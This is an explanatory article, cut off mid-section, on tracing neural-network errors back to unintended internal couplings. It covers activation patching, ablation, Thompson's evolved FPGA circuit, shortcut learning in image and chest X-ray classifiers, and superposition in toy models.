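# Diagnosing unintended internal couplings in deep networks from their failures

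## What an internal coupling is and how a failure can expose it

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs match the examples well enough. Nobody writes down the steps a trained network takes from input to output, and in almost all cases its developers do not understand them, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network can therefore come to depend on internal connections that nobody planned. Many of these do no harm. Others go unnoticed while the inputs resemble the training examples, and then cause an error that looks senseless from outside. Diagnosis means working back from the error to the connection that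 caused it. Most of the tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks.

### Activations, features and circuits

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, combines them using its weights, and applies a simple non-linear function to produce a new list. These numbers, called activations, depend on the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes one list of activations per token.

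A single position in the list is a neuron. Many neurons do not stand for a single concept. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look at directions. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed weighting of the neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, usually as a direction. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the property. Some language models, however, represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction captures. Feature directions may also overlap when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Researchers train second networks, called sparse autoencoders,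 to separate the features.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that someone has proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. It remains a hypothesis until tests support it.

### Coupling as the result of an intervention

Two quantities inside a network are coupled if changing one changes the other while the input stays the same. Call them A and B, where B may also be the output. The size of the coupling is a difference between two averages:

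E[B | do(A = a₁)] − E[B | do(A = a₀)]

E is the average. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the experimenter overwrites A with the given value partway through the run and lets the rest of the computation continue. This differs from collecting inputs on which A happens to have that value.

An ordinary feedforward network has no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention determine every activation (*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, 2026). The average is therefore over a sample of inputs, each run through the network twice, once with A set to a₁ and once with A set to a₀. This average can be zero even when A affects B. For example, if raising A adds one to B on half the inputs and subtracts one on the other half, the effects cancel.

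An unintended coupling is one that the designers neither specified nor expected and that the task does not need. Measuring A and B is not enough to determine whether a coupling is unintended, because that depends on what the network is for.

A may not affect B even if the two rise and fall together, because something earlier in the network may drive both. In that case, overwriting A leaves B unchanged. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, where a chatbot declines a harmful request. Activations at some layer may predict refusal accurately either because that layer helps to produce it or because earlier layers encode some other concept that affects both the layer and the refusal. Observation alone cannot separate the two cases, but intervening on the layer can.

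Correlation can also miss an existing coupling. If A hardly varies on ordinary inputs, it correlates with nothing on them, even though changing A might change the output a great deal. The coupling shows up only when an unusual input changes A.

### Thompson's evolved circuit

The best-known example of a hidden dependence in a system that nobody designed by hand comes from electronics. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) reported an experiment at the University of Sussex in which an evolutionary algorithm configured a real field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of cells whose functions and connections software can reset. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at a steady five volts for one tone and zero for the other. It could use 100 cells, with no clock or outside components. Each cell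 passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods about five orders of magnitude longer than its parts' reaction time. The algorithm started with 50 random configurations, then repeatedly scored each one on the chip and bred from the better ones. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared after around 4,100 generations.

Thompson then asked which cells the circuit used. Tracing the wires showed that only about half had a connected path to the output. For a stricter test, he wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, measured performance again and kept the clamp only if performance had not got worse. This left 32 cells that mattered, and a few of them had no connected path to the output. Clamping the ones in the top-left corner did slight damage, such as unwanted pulses or a short delay. Clamping another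 degraded the circuit severely, although none of that cell's neighbours took its function output as an input.

Thompson suspected that the odd cells acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with neighbouring cells, but did not establish which. Later analysis partly explained their influence by showing that they lie on or beside the paths of signals whose timing is critical, and that disturbing them has much the same effect as changing those signals' delays. It remained unknown how the circuit measured the length of a pulse.

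The comparison with neural networks is limited because a network has no counterpart to stray electromagnetic fields. Every influence of A on B runs through weights that anyone with the file can list, but there are far too many routes to pick out the important ones from that list. The clamping test does carry over, and it finds dependencies without relying on anyone's idea of where they ought to be.

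Changes in temperature and position on the chip showed that the circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but at 43°C and 23.5°C its output began to flicker for one of the two tones. The circuit could keep time only through the physical behaviour of its components, which shifts with temperature. Moving the configuration to a different region of the same chip lowered the best circuit's score by about 7 per cent.

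### Simon on what failure reveals

Simon (1996) gives a general argument in *The Sciences of the Artificial* for why internal couplings come to light at the limits of a system's operating range. He treats an artifact as a meeting point between an inner environment, its materials and organisation, and an outer one, the surroundings in which it operates. If the artifact is well adapted to a goal, the goal and the surroundings are enough to predict most of what it does, so good performance reveals little about its mechanism. For example, watching the hands of a clock that keeps time won't show whether a weight or a battery drives it.

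That changes when the surroundings demand more than the inner system can deliver. Simon gives the example of an electric motor that has to reverse faster than the laws of mechanics and electromagnetism allow. His other example is a bridge, which we treat as a level surface for traffic until someone overloads it and we learn the strength of its materials. Simon writes that "in a taxing environment we would learn something about its internal structure", but mainly about the parts that limited performance. A buckled girder, for instance, is poor evidence about the rest of the bridge. Likewise, a network's error on an unusual input is a clue to whatever failed on that input, but it may not explain the rest of the mechanism.

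### From a failure to a suspected cause

Diagnosis usually has five steps: reproducing the failure, finding the smallest input change that removes it, locating the internal difference between the failing and working runs, intervening on that difference, and predicting new failures. In an invented example, a company uses a language model to sort incoming letters into "urgent" and "routine", and the model marks a routine letter about an invoice as urgent.

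Many language models pick each output token partly at random, so a single rerun is weak evidence about whether the error is reproducible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) recommends controlling the random seed or sampling repeatedly. Suppose the letter comes out as urgent in all 50 runs.

The search for the smallest change has a precedent in ordinary software. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* describes Delta Debugging, an algorithm that automatically tests altered versions of an input to narrow down which parts are needed to produce a failure. In one case, the Mozilla web browser had crashed after 95 user actions, and the algorithm reduced them to three. It also reduced 896 lines of a web page to the single line responsible. The same method can isolate the difference between a working input and a failing one, which is what we need to diagnose a network. In the invented case,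 the search ends at the word "violin", because the model marks the letter as routine when that word is replaced with "guitar".

The choice of replacement determines what the later steps can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" traces how the model handles the landmark, while comparing it with the Italian version traces how the model handles the language. Similarly, comparing violin with guitar cannot reveal a component that responds alike to all musical instruments, even if the error depends on it. Long inputs are harder still. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) notes that realistic failures can involve thousands of tokens, more than many interpretability tools can handle, and that direct applications to such failures remain limited. It compares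 the model's score for the wrong token with its score for the right one and traces the difference back to input tokens and internal states.

The next step is to look inside the network, and software debugging has an earlier method for doing this with programs. Zeller's *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs* describes how to narrow down the difference between the internal states of a passing run and a failing run by altering variables and observing the outcome. In a network, the two runs may differ in almost every activation after the changed word, so a list of differences is not much help. A linear probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property, such as urgency, from a weighted sum of activations, can help interpret them. If the probe gives similar readings for both letters before the twelfth layer and different readings from that layer on, there is reason to suspect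 the twelfth layer.

A coupling found with a probe is only suspected, because a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu (2026) reports that probes on a Qwen language model ranked a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2 per cent of the time. The model's own answers trailed that score by 53 percentage points. Basu then tried four methods of using this internal information to correct the answers, and the best fixed only a minority of the errors. Either the model made little use of the information or the methods were too crude to exploit it, and the probes' accuracy does not show which.

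### Intervening on the suspect

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value, such as its average over many inputs, and the experimenter looks at what stops working. Thompson's clamping was an ablation on a silicon chip. A component may carry several kinds of information at once, and ablation removes all of them. It can also push the network into a state that no real input would produce.

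Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter saves activations from a run on one input, copies them into a run on another, and checks whether the output moves towards that of the first. Repeating this layer by layer shows which layers carry the relevant difference. With the two letters, copying activations from the guitar run into the violin run tests whether they are enough to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the right answer depends on the activations that were replaced.

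The two tests can disagree, as an example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose the letter comes out as routine only if two components both carry their guitar values. Copying either one alone into the violin run then changes nothing, although both belong to the mechanism. Copying either component's violin value into the guitar run does change the answer, so that test finds both. If either component is enough by itself, the results are reversed. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the method to non-experts, therefore goes too far when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else.

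Disabling a component can also mislead because other parts of the network may compensate. Some networks contain backup components that become active when the main one is disabled. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the remaining 30 per cent understates what the main component normally does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a parallel with zebra finches, in which suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to it causes only a temporary deficit. The measured effect therefore depends on both the component and how the rest of the system reacts. On their account, even a clean result shows only that a component matters, not what it computes.

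Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, at an adjustable strength, to test whether that direction can drive the behaviour. If adding the supposed urgency direction turns routine letters into urgent ones, the direction has some control over the sorting, but this doesn't show that it affected the sorting of the violin letter. Steering can also fail to change behaviour reliably even when a probe along the same direction reads the property well, as in cases cited by Joshi and colleagues.

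### One error, several mechanisms

Suppose the violin letter fails every time, the guitar letter never does, and copying one layer's activations from the guitar run into the violin run repairs the error. Several causes could explain both the error and the successful patch. The training letters may have mentioned violins mainly in urgent claims from one insurer, so that the word became a shortcut, a cue that happened to predict the right answer in training. Or the training data may have contained no such pattern, and the directions for violins and for urgency overlap anyway. The architecture might mix information about the instrument into the part of the computation that judges urgency. Or a later round of training on a narrow batch of letters might have changed a representation that both concepts share.

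More data of the same kind may not help. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Different algorithms also passed causal tests for matching the same network. These networks are far simpler than language models, but even a complete search of them did not single out one explanation.

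The last step of the procedure, prediction, can distinguish between the four explanations. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they count the ability to predict and explain unusual failures among the ways to validate an explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats whether predictions come true as evidence for or against the understanding behind them. If the insurer's letters caused the failure, other phrases typical of that insurer should also make a letter urgent. If overlapping directions caused it, other words whose activations lie close to the violin's should also produce false alarms, even words that never appeared in an urgent letter. If the architecture mixes the information, moving the word to another part of the letter may weaken the effect. If the later training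 caused the failure, a copy of the model saved before that training should sort the violin letter correctly.

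## The case that the fault lies in the training data

Of the four explanations for the misfiled violin letter, the one about the insurer's claims needs no theory of what happens inside the network. If "violin" helps predict "urgent" in the training letters, a network that relies on the word has learned something true about those letters. On this view, an odd coupling reflects a pattern in the data, and examining the data is the way to find its cause.

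*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many seemingly unrelated failures of deep networks have this one cause. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on fresh data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically. A network that recognises cows on grassland but misses them on a beach has learned a rule that depends on the grass. Rats in one experiment seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The fault was in the maze, where smell gave the same answers as colour.

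The strongest argument for this view comes from a toy experiment in the same paper. A small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to tell them apart by location. At least three rules fitted the training pictures, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures favoured shape, the rule people expect, over the other two, so the network could not infer which rule its designers wanted.

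### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 500 photographs with a horse and 500 without. A photographer's tag appears on 475 of the horse pictures (95 per cent) and 25 of the others (5 per cent). A rule based only on the tag, which predicts "horse" when the tag is present and "no horse" when it is absent, classifies 475 pictures in each group correctly, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. If the tags are removed, the same rule predicts "no horse" for every picture and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

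An ordinary test would not reveal this. Developers usually hold back a random portion of their photographs for testing, so the tag is as common on the test horses as on the training horses, and the tag rule scores about 95 per cent again. With 200 test pictures, it would miss about five untagged horses and raise about five false alarms on tagged pictures of something else. To discover the problem, someone would have to look through those ten pictures and notice the tag. A model that went by the animal itself, but was right only 93 per cent of the time, would score lower than the tag rule. Geirhos and colleagues therefore want developers to test routinely on data that differ from the training set in a known way, such as photographs without tags.

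### Why training favours the easier cue

The example also shows how training can settle on the tag even though shape is the better predictor. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, each picture pushes on the weights in proportion to y − p. Here y is the right answer (1 for a horse, 0 for none) and p is the probability of a horse that the network currently gives. Let s be +1 if the picture shows a horse's shape and −1 if it does not. The total push towards relying on shape is then

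Σ (y − p) s

where the sum runs over all the pictures. At the start the network gives every picture a probability of 0.5, so the push is 1,000 × 0.5 = 500. The same sum for the tag comes to 450, because the 50 exceptions push the other way. If both cues were equally easy to compute, shape would win.

The tag is easier to learn than the horse's shape. The tag is the same few marks in the same corner, whereas a horse's outline changes with pose, distance and light, and the network has to build a detector for it over several layers before it has any s to rely on. Suppose the network learns the tag first and now gives 0.95 to tagged pictures and 0.05 to untagged ones. The push towards shape drops to 950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95, less than a fifth of what it was. Half of the remaining push comes from the 50 exceptions. If there were no exceptions, the push would shrink towards zero as the network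 grew more confident.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that once a network has little left to learn from a shortcut, the exceptions to it have more influence on training, and that in capable models this is enough to overcome the preference for the simple cue. It also cites Hermann and colleagues (2024), who found that a network's choice of features depends on both how reliably a feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input.

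Ease of extraction alone can determine which feature a network uses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues (2020) in which every input joined two images, a handwritten digit and a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car and the other paired a 1 with a truck, so either half predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph for another did not change their answers. Neither larger networks nor several standard remedies changed this.

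Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference by treating learning as compression, where the best rule minimises the total bits needed to describe the rule itself and the labels given that rule. Under the tag rule, the labels of the horse pictures still take about 0.29 bits each to describe, because of the exceptions. If a perfect shape rule took 10,000 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it would give a shorter total description only beyond about 35,000 photographs. More data of the same kind can therefore move a learner off a shortcut, but only if the data keep including exceptions. Kasetty and colleagues also identify the opposite case, in which limiting the data keeps a learner from picking up a complex but unreliable cue. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from one feature to another as the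 theory predicted.

### Tracing a decision back to the pixels

A developer may know that shortcuts are likely without knowing which one a model has learned. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen, Samek, Müller and colleagues tried to identify the shortcut from the model's decisions. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

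Their basic tool is layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's score for a class, such as "horse", and shares that score out among the neurons of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. The rule for each step is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j has received from the layer above, and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, typically its activation times the connecting weight. If neuron j has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. A neuron that feeds several others adds up its shares from all of them. Because each step only divides the relevance, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score, and a program can display them as a heat map.

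The rule assigns excessively large values when contributions nearly cancel. If the two inputs had contributed 3 and −2, they would receive 18 and −12, even though the total relevance to be shared is only 6. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator or handle positive and negative contributions separately. The heat map depends on which version is used, and people dispute how far to trust heat maps in general. Relevance propagation also does not alter the network, so a heat map does not measure a coupling in the sense defined earlier, though it suggests where in the image to intervene.

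Nobody can study thousands of heat maps one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues added a second method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, which sorts them:

1. Compute a heat map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heat maps to a common size, 20 by 20 in the main experiments.
3. Link each heat map to the few others that most resemble it, and use the resulting network of links to divide the maps into groups.
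4. Work out how many distinct groups there are. The links define a matrix whose eigenvalues (numbers that summarise its structure) include one zero for each completely separate group, and values near zero for groups with only weak ties. A sudden jump after the first few small eigenvalues therefore suggests how many strategies the model has.
5. Optionally, plot the maps in two dimensions so that similar ones lie close together.

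A person then looks at the groups. The method works on heat maps rather than the photographs because two photographs may look different and still get their label for the same reason.

### The horse tag in PASCAL VOC

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes that researchers had used for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on its 2007 test pictures. The models performed almost equally well on horses, with average precision (a score out of 100 for ranking the right pictures first) of 80.45 and 81.60. But in their heat maps, one model's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the other's was concentrated on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

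About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag, and those pictures came from a single online collection about horses. As far as the team could tell, nobody had noticed the tag. When they removed it from a picture, the second model no longer recognised the horse, while the first model's answer barely changed. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the second model answered "horse". These edits are interventions on the input, so the evidence that the second model relied on the tag does not come from the heat maps alone.

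SpRAy found four strategies that the second model used to classify images as horses. One relied on a horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The other two both relied on the tag, and were separate because it sits in a different place in upright and wide pictures. The same model recognised boats mostly by the water beneath them, and it classified a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

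The model that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, though people often retell the case as a story about deep networks. This older design summarises small patches of an image with hand-designed measurements and applies a linear rule to the result. The deep network relied on the horse itself. The two models were also trained on different data. The Fisher vector model was trained only on the 2007 PASCAL pictures, while the network was trained first on ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection, and then on the 2012 edition of PASCAL. ImageNet has classes for zebras and sorrel horses, so the network already had detectors for horse-like animals before it was trained on PASCAL.

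Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference to several causes. The Fisher vector model divides the image into regions and gives each its own set of numbers, which makes it easy to put all the weight on one corner. The 2007 pictures were also few and not very diverse, whereas the network could use what it had learned from ImageNet. Since the model, training pictures and earlier training all changed together, the comparison cannot show how much each of them mattered. Still, not every model came to depend on the tag just because it was in a benchmark.

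The deep network had its own shortcut. It accepts only square images, so the developers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue borders, which the network learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding changed its output considerably. The team had missed this when they went through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only with SpRAy. The cue came from the developers' preparation of the data, so a search of the original photographs would not have found it.

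### Chest X-rays

Two medical studies measured the damage such shortcuts do. Both used older convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a model on NIH and Mount Sinai images and kept the Indiana images for an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, where 0.5 is chance. The model scored 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

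The reason was the mix of patients. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones, so the hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia. A rule that ranked images only by hospital scored 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from these two sources. Metal markers that technicians place on the patient were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough by themselves to identify the hospital.

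When Zech and colleagues tested the joint model on each training hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as models trained at only one hospital. Much of its internal score of 0.931 therefore came from telling the hospitals apart. This shortcut inflated the internal score more than it harmed the model elsewhere, since the joint model scored at least as well in Indiana as the single-hospital models did.

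Their most informative experiment changed the data and kept the network design the same. They drew five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients overall, and varied only the share of cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
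| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the gap between internal and external scores nearly disappeared. The model's internal scores rose as the hospital became more predictive. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and models trained at a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as on their own patients. Still, the pattern in the table is what we would expect if the fault lies in the training data.

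The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more extreme case. Early developers had few X-rays of infected patients and often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Anything that distinguished the sources then predicted the disease perfectly, as a tag would in the horse example if it appeared on every picture of a horse and no others. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

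DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations. The gap remained when they used simpler models, and when they changed the original models' labels to allow for infected patients whose X-rays look normal. Heat maps highlighted the left and right markers, the image edges and the position of the shoulders. When the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the model's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

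Two of their findings complicate the advice to test on outside data. Training on the Spanish images produced a similar gap in the other direction, so taking both classes from the same region did not prevent the problem. Some shortcuts also worked in both datasets. A network can detect a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam in images from a new hospital, and if these go with the disease there too, the network can score well on an external test by using the shortcut. The published version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent.

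Later work mostly supports this. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) cites several systematic reviews in which most of the COVID-19 models failed external tests. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for the cues directly, using networks that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between the classes of COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. But good curation does not guarantee that a model will generalize. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 model whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 between two sets of patients at the same institution. *A Pipeline for Automated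 Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that the problem extends beyond COVID-19 and particular architectures, and that adding data does not necessarily help.

Some medical models still perform well on data from a new source. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, 2021) tested eight chest X-ray models on images from an outside source. None did significantly worse than radiologists, and five did significantly better. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is therefore common but not inevitable. A model may stay accurate because it relies on signs of disease in the lungs or because its shortcut still works.

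### Sentence patterns in language models

Text can contain cues that are harder to see than a tag. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* whether a language model can learn to associate a subject area with a grammatical pattern, meaning a particular sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

They built the association into the data on purpose. Starting from facts in Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to, they wrote 21,606 training examples in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. They worded the patterns to give no hint of the subject. Facts about countries, for example, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They then further trained the 1, 7 and 13 billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, an open family of language models, on these examples. They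 tested the models by asking for the same kind of fact either in its usual pattern or in the pattern of another subject, such as asking about a country in the pattern used for genre, while keeping the right answer the same.

In the versions tuned to follow instructions, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.42 for the smallest model, from 0.92 to 0.51 for the middle one and from 0.94 to 0.40 for the largest, so being larger did not prevent the drop. The models had come to depend on a pattern unrelated to the facts, and the researchers knew its source because they had put it in the training data. A natural training set contains many such patterns at once, and no one knows in advance which of them matter.

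### What the data leave open

The main objection is that training data show which cues were available, but not which of them a network used or where inside it the cue joined the rest of the computation. In the experiment with digits and photographs, both halves of the image predicted the label perfectly, so the labels cannot explain why the networks relied on the digit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports other networks that do attend to the photograph half. With the star and moon pictures, the architecture also matters, because a convolutional network cannot easily use the location-based shortcut that the fully connected one used. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that architecture, training data, the measure of error and the training procedure together determine which solution is easy to learn.

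*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites a study in which networks favoured simple functions while their weights were still random, before they had seen any data. Chance also affects what networks learn. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) summarises findings by D'Amour and colleagues (2022) that models with equal performance in training often behave differently once in use. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave's team audited hundreds of models partly because randomness in training can lead the same procedure to produce a range of models.

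Defenders of the data account can grant all this and still argue that the data explain why one network depends on a hospital marker and another does not. Most networks tend to rely on simple cues, so that tendency cannot explain the difference. The experiment with the five groups of patients is their best evidence, because the network's design stayed fixed and the gap varied with the data. Biases that look built in may also owe something to the data. Image classifiers, for example, tend to rely on texture more than shape, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that the training images and the alterations developers make to them can matter as much as the architecture.

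This reply explains why a dependence exists, at least where someone has varied the data and watched the dependence change, but not where in the network it sits. Swapping markers on an X-ray shows that the marker affects the diagnosis, but the effect could run through one layer or many, and could share components the network uses to interpret the lungs. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know when the model will fail, but it matters to someone who wants to alter the connection without disturbing the rest of the network.

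The data account also risks becoming impossible to refute. A large dataset contains so many accidental correlations that anyone who searches hard enough will usually find one that fits a given error. Finding that violins were slightly more common in urgent mail is therefore not enough to explain the violin letter. The evidence for the account is stronger if removing or balancing those letters and retraining eliminates the error, while removing an equal number of other letters does not. If the error persists after violins and urgency no longer go together in the training letters, it must have another cause.

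## The case that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and the dispute over it

If balancing the training letters does not fix the violin error, the cause may be how the network stores what it has learned. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, far fewer than the number of concepts worth representing. One theory holds that networks therefore represent unrelated concepts with overlapping directions, so that "violin" produces a weak false signal for "urgent" even though no training letter linked the two. The theory shaped much of interpretability research after 2022. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish it argued that he and his colleagues had misread its best-known evidence.

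### Why a network might let features overlap

The theory began as an explanation of polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to show how such neurons could arise.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n. Superposition can therefore give a network many more features than neurons, provided the network can tolerate some interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with it. The amount of interference depends on how often features are active. Few letters mention a violin, for example, so the violin feature is almost always inactive and seldom interferes with other features.

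The toy network takes a list x of n feature values, squeezes it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same table turned on its side, measures how far h lies along each direction. The bias b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. In the training data each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

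L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions, because the errors from overlap outweigh the gain. The ReLU removes any negative false signal, and a negative bias can push small positive ones below zero so that they are removed too. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with two dimensions on five features of differing importance. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

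### How a pentagon misreads two features at once

The features, numbered 0 to 4, have directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart, and every bias is −0.31. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features two steps apart. The table gives the network's reading of each feature, with an arrow where the ReLU turns a negative number into zero.

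| Feature read | Only 0 active | 0 and 2 both active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 | 1 − 0.809 − 0.31 → 0 |
| 1 | 0.309 − 0.31 → 0 | 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.31 = 0.308 |
| 2 | −0.809 − 0.31 → 0 | 1 − 0.809 − 0.31 → 0 |
| 3 | −0.809 − 0.31 → 0 | 0.309 − 0.809 − 0.31 → 0 |
| 4 | 0.309 − 0.31 → 0 | 0.309 − 0.809 − 0.31 → 0 |

When feature 0 is active alone, it comes out weaker than it went in, but no absent feature appears in the output. When features 0 and 2 are active together, both vanish and the network outputs feature 1, which was absent from the input. Testing the features one at a time would never reveal this error. Neighbouring pairs don't produce it either. If 0 and 1 are both active, each comes out at 0.999 and the others stay at zero. Only the five pairs that lie two steps apart fail this way.

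A later layer cannot repair the error, because h is the same as it would be if only feature 1 were active, at 0.618. The directions of features 0 and 2 add up to a vector of that length along direction 1.

Packing features together is worthwhile because each is rarely active, but that rarity also makes the fault hard to detect. If each feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on 1 per cent of them. If each is active on 1 per cent, the pair is active together on one input in 10,000, and a test set of ordinary size may contain no such input.

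For the violin letter, this suggests looking at what else the letter mentions. "Violin" and "invoice" might produce a reading of "urgent" only when they appear together, so removing either word would fix the error. A shortcut learned from the insurer's claims would instead make "violin" push any letter toward "urgent".

### Separating the packed features

The builder of a toy network knows its features in advance. In a real network, researchers have to find the directions, and their main tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder. It converts the activations h into a much longer list f of feature strengths, and then rebuilds h from that list:

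f = ReLU(Eh + c)

ĥ = Df + d

Each column of D is the direction of one feature in the learned dictionary, and c and d are biases. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise

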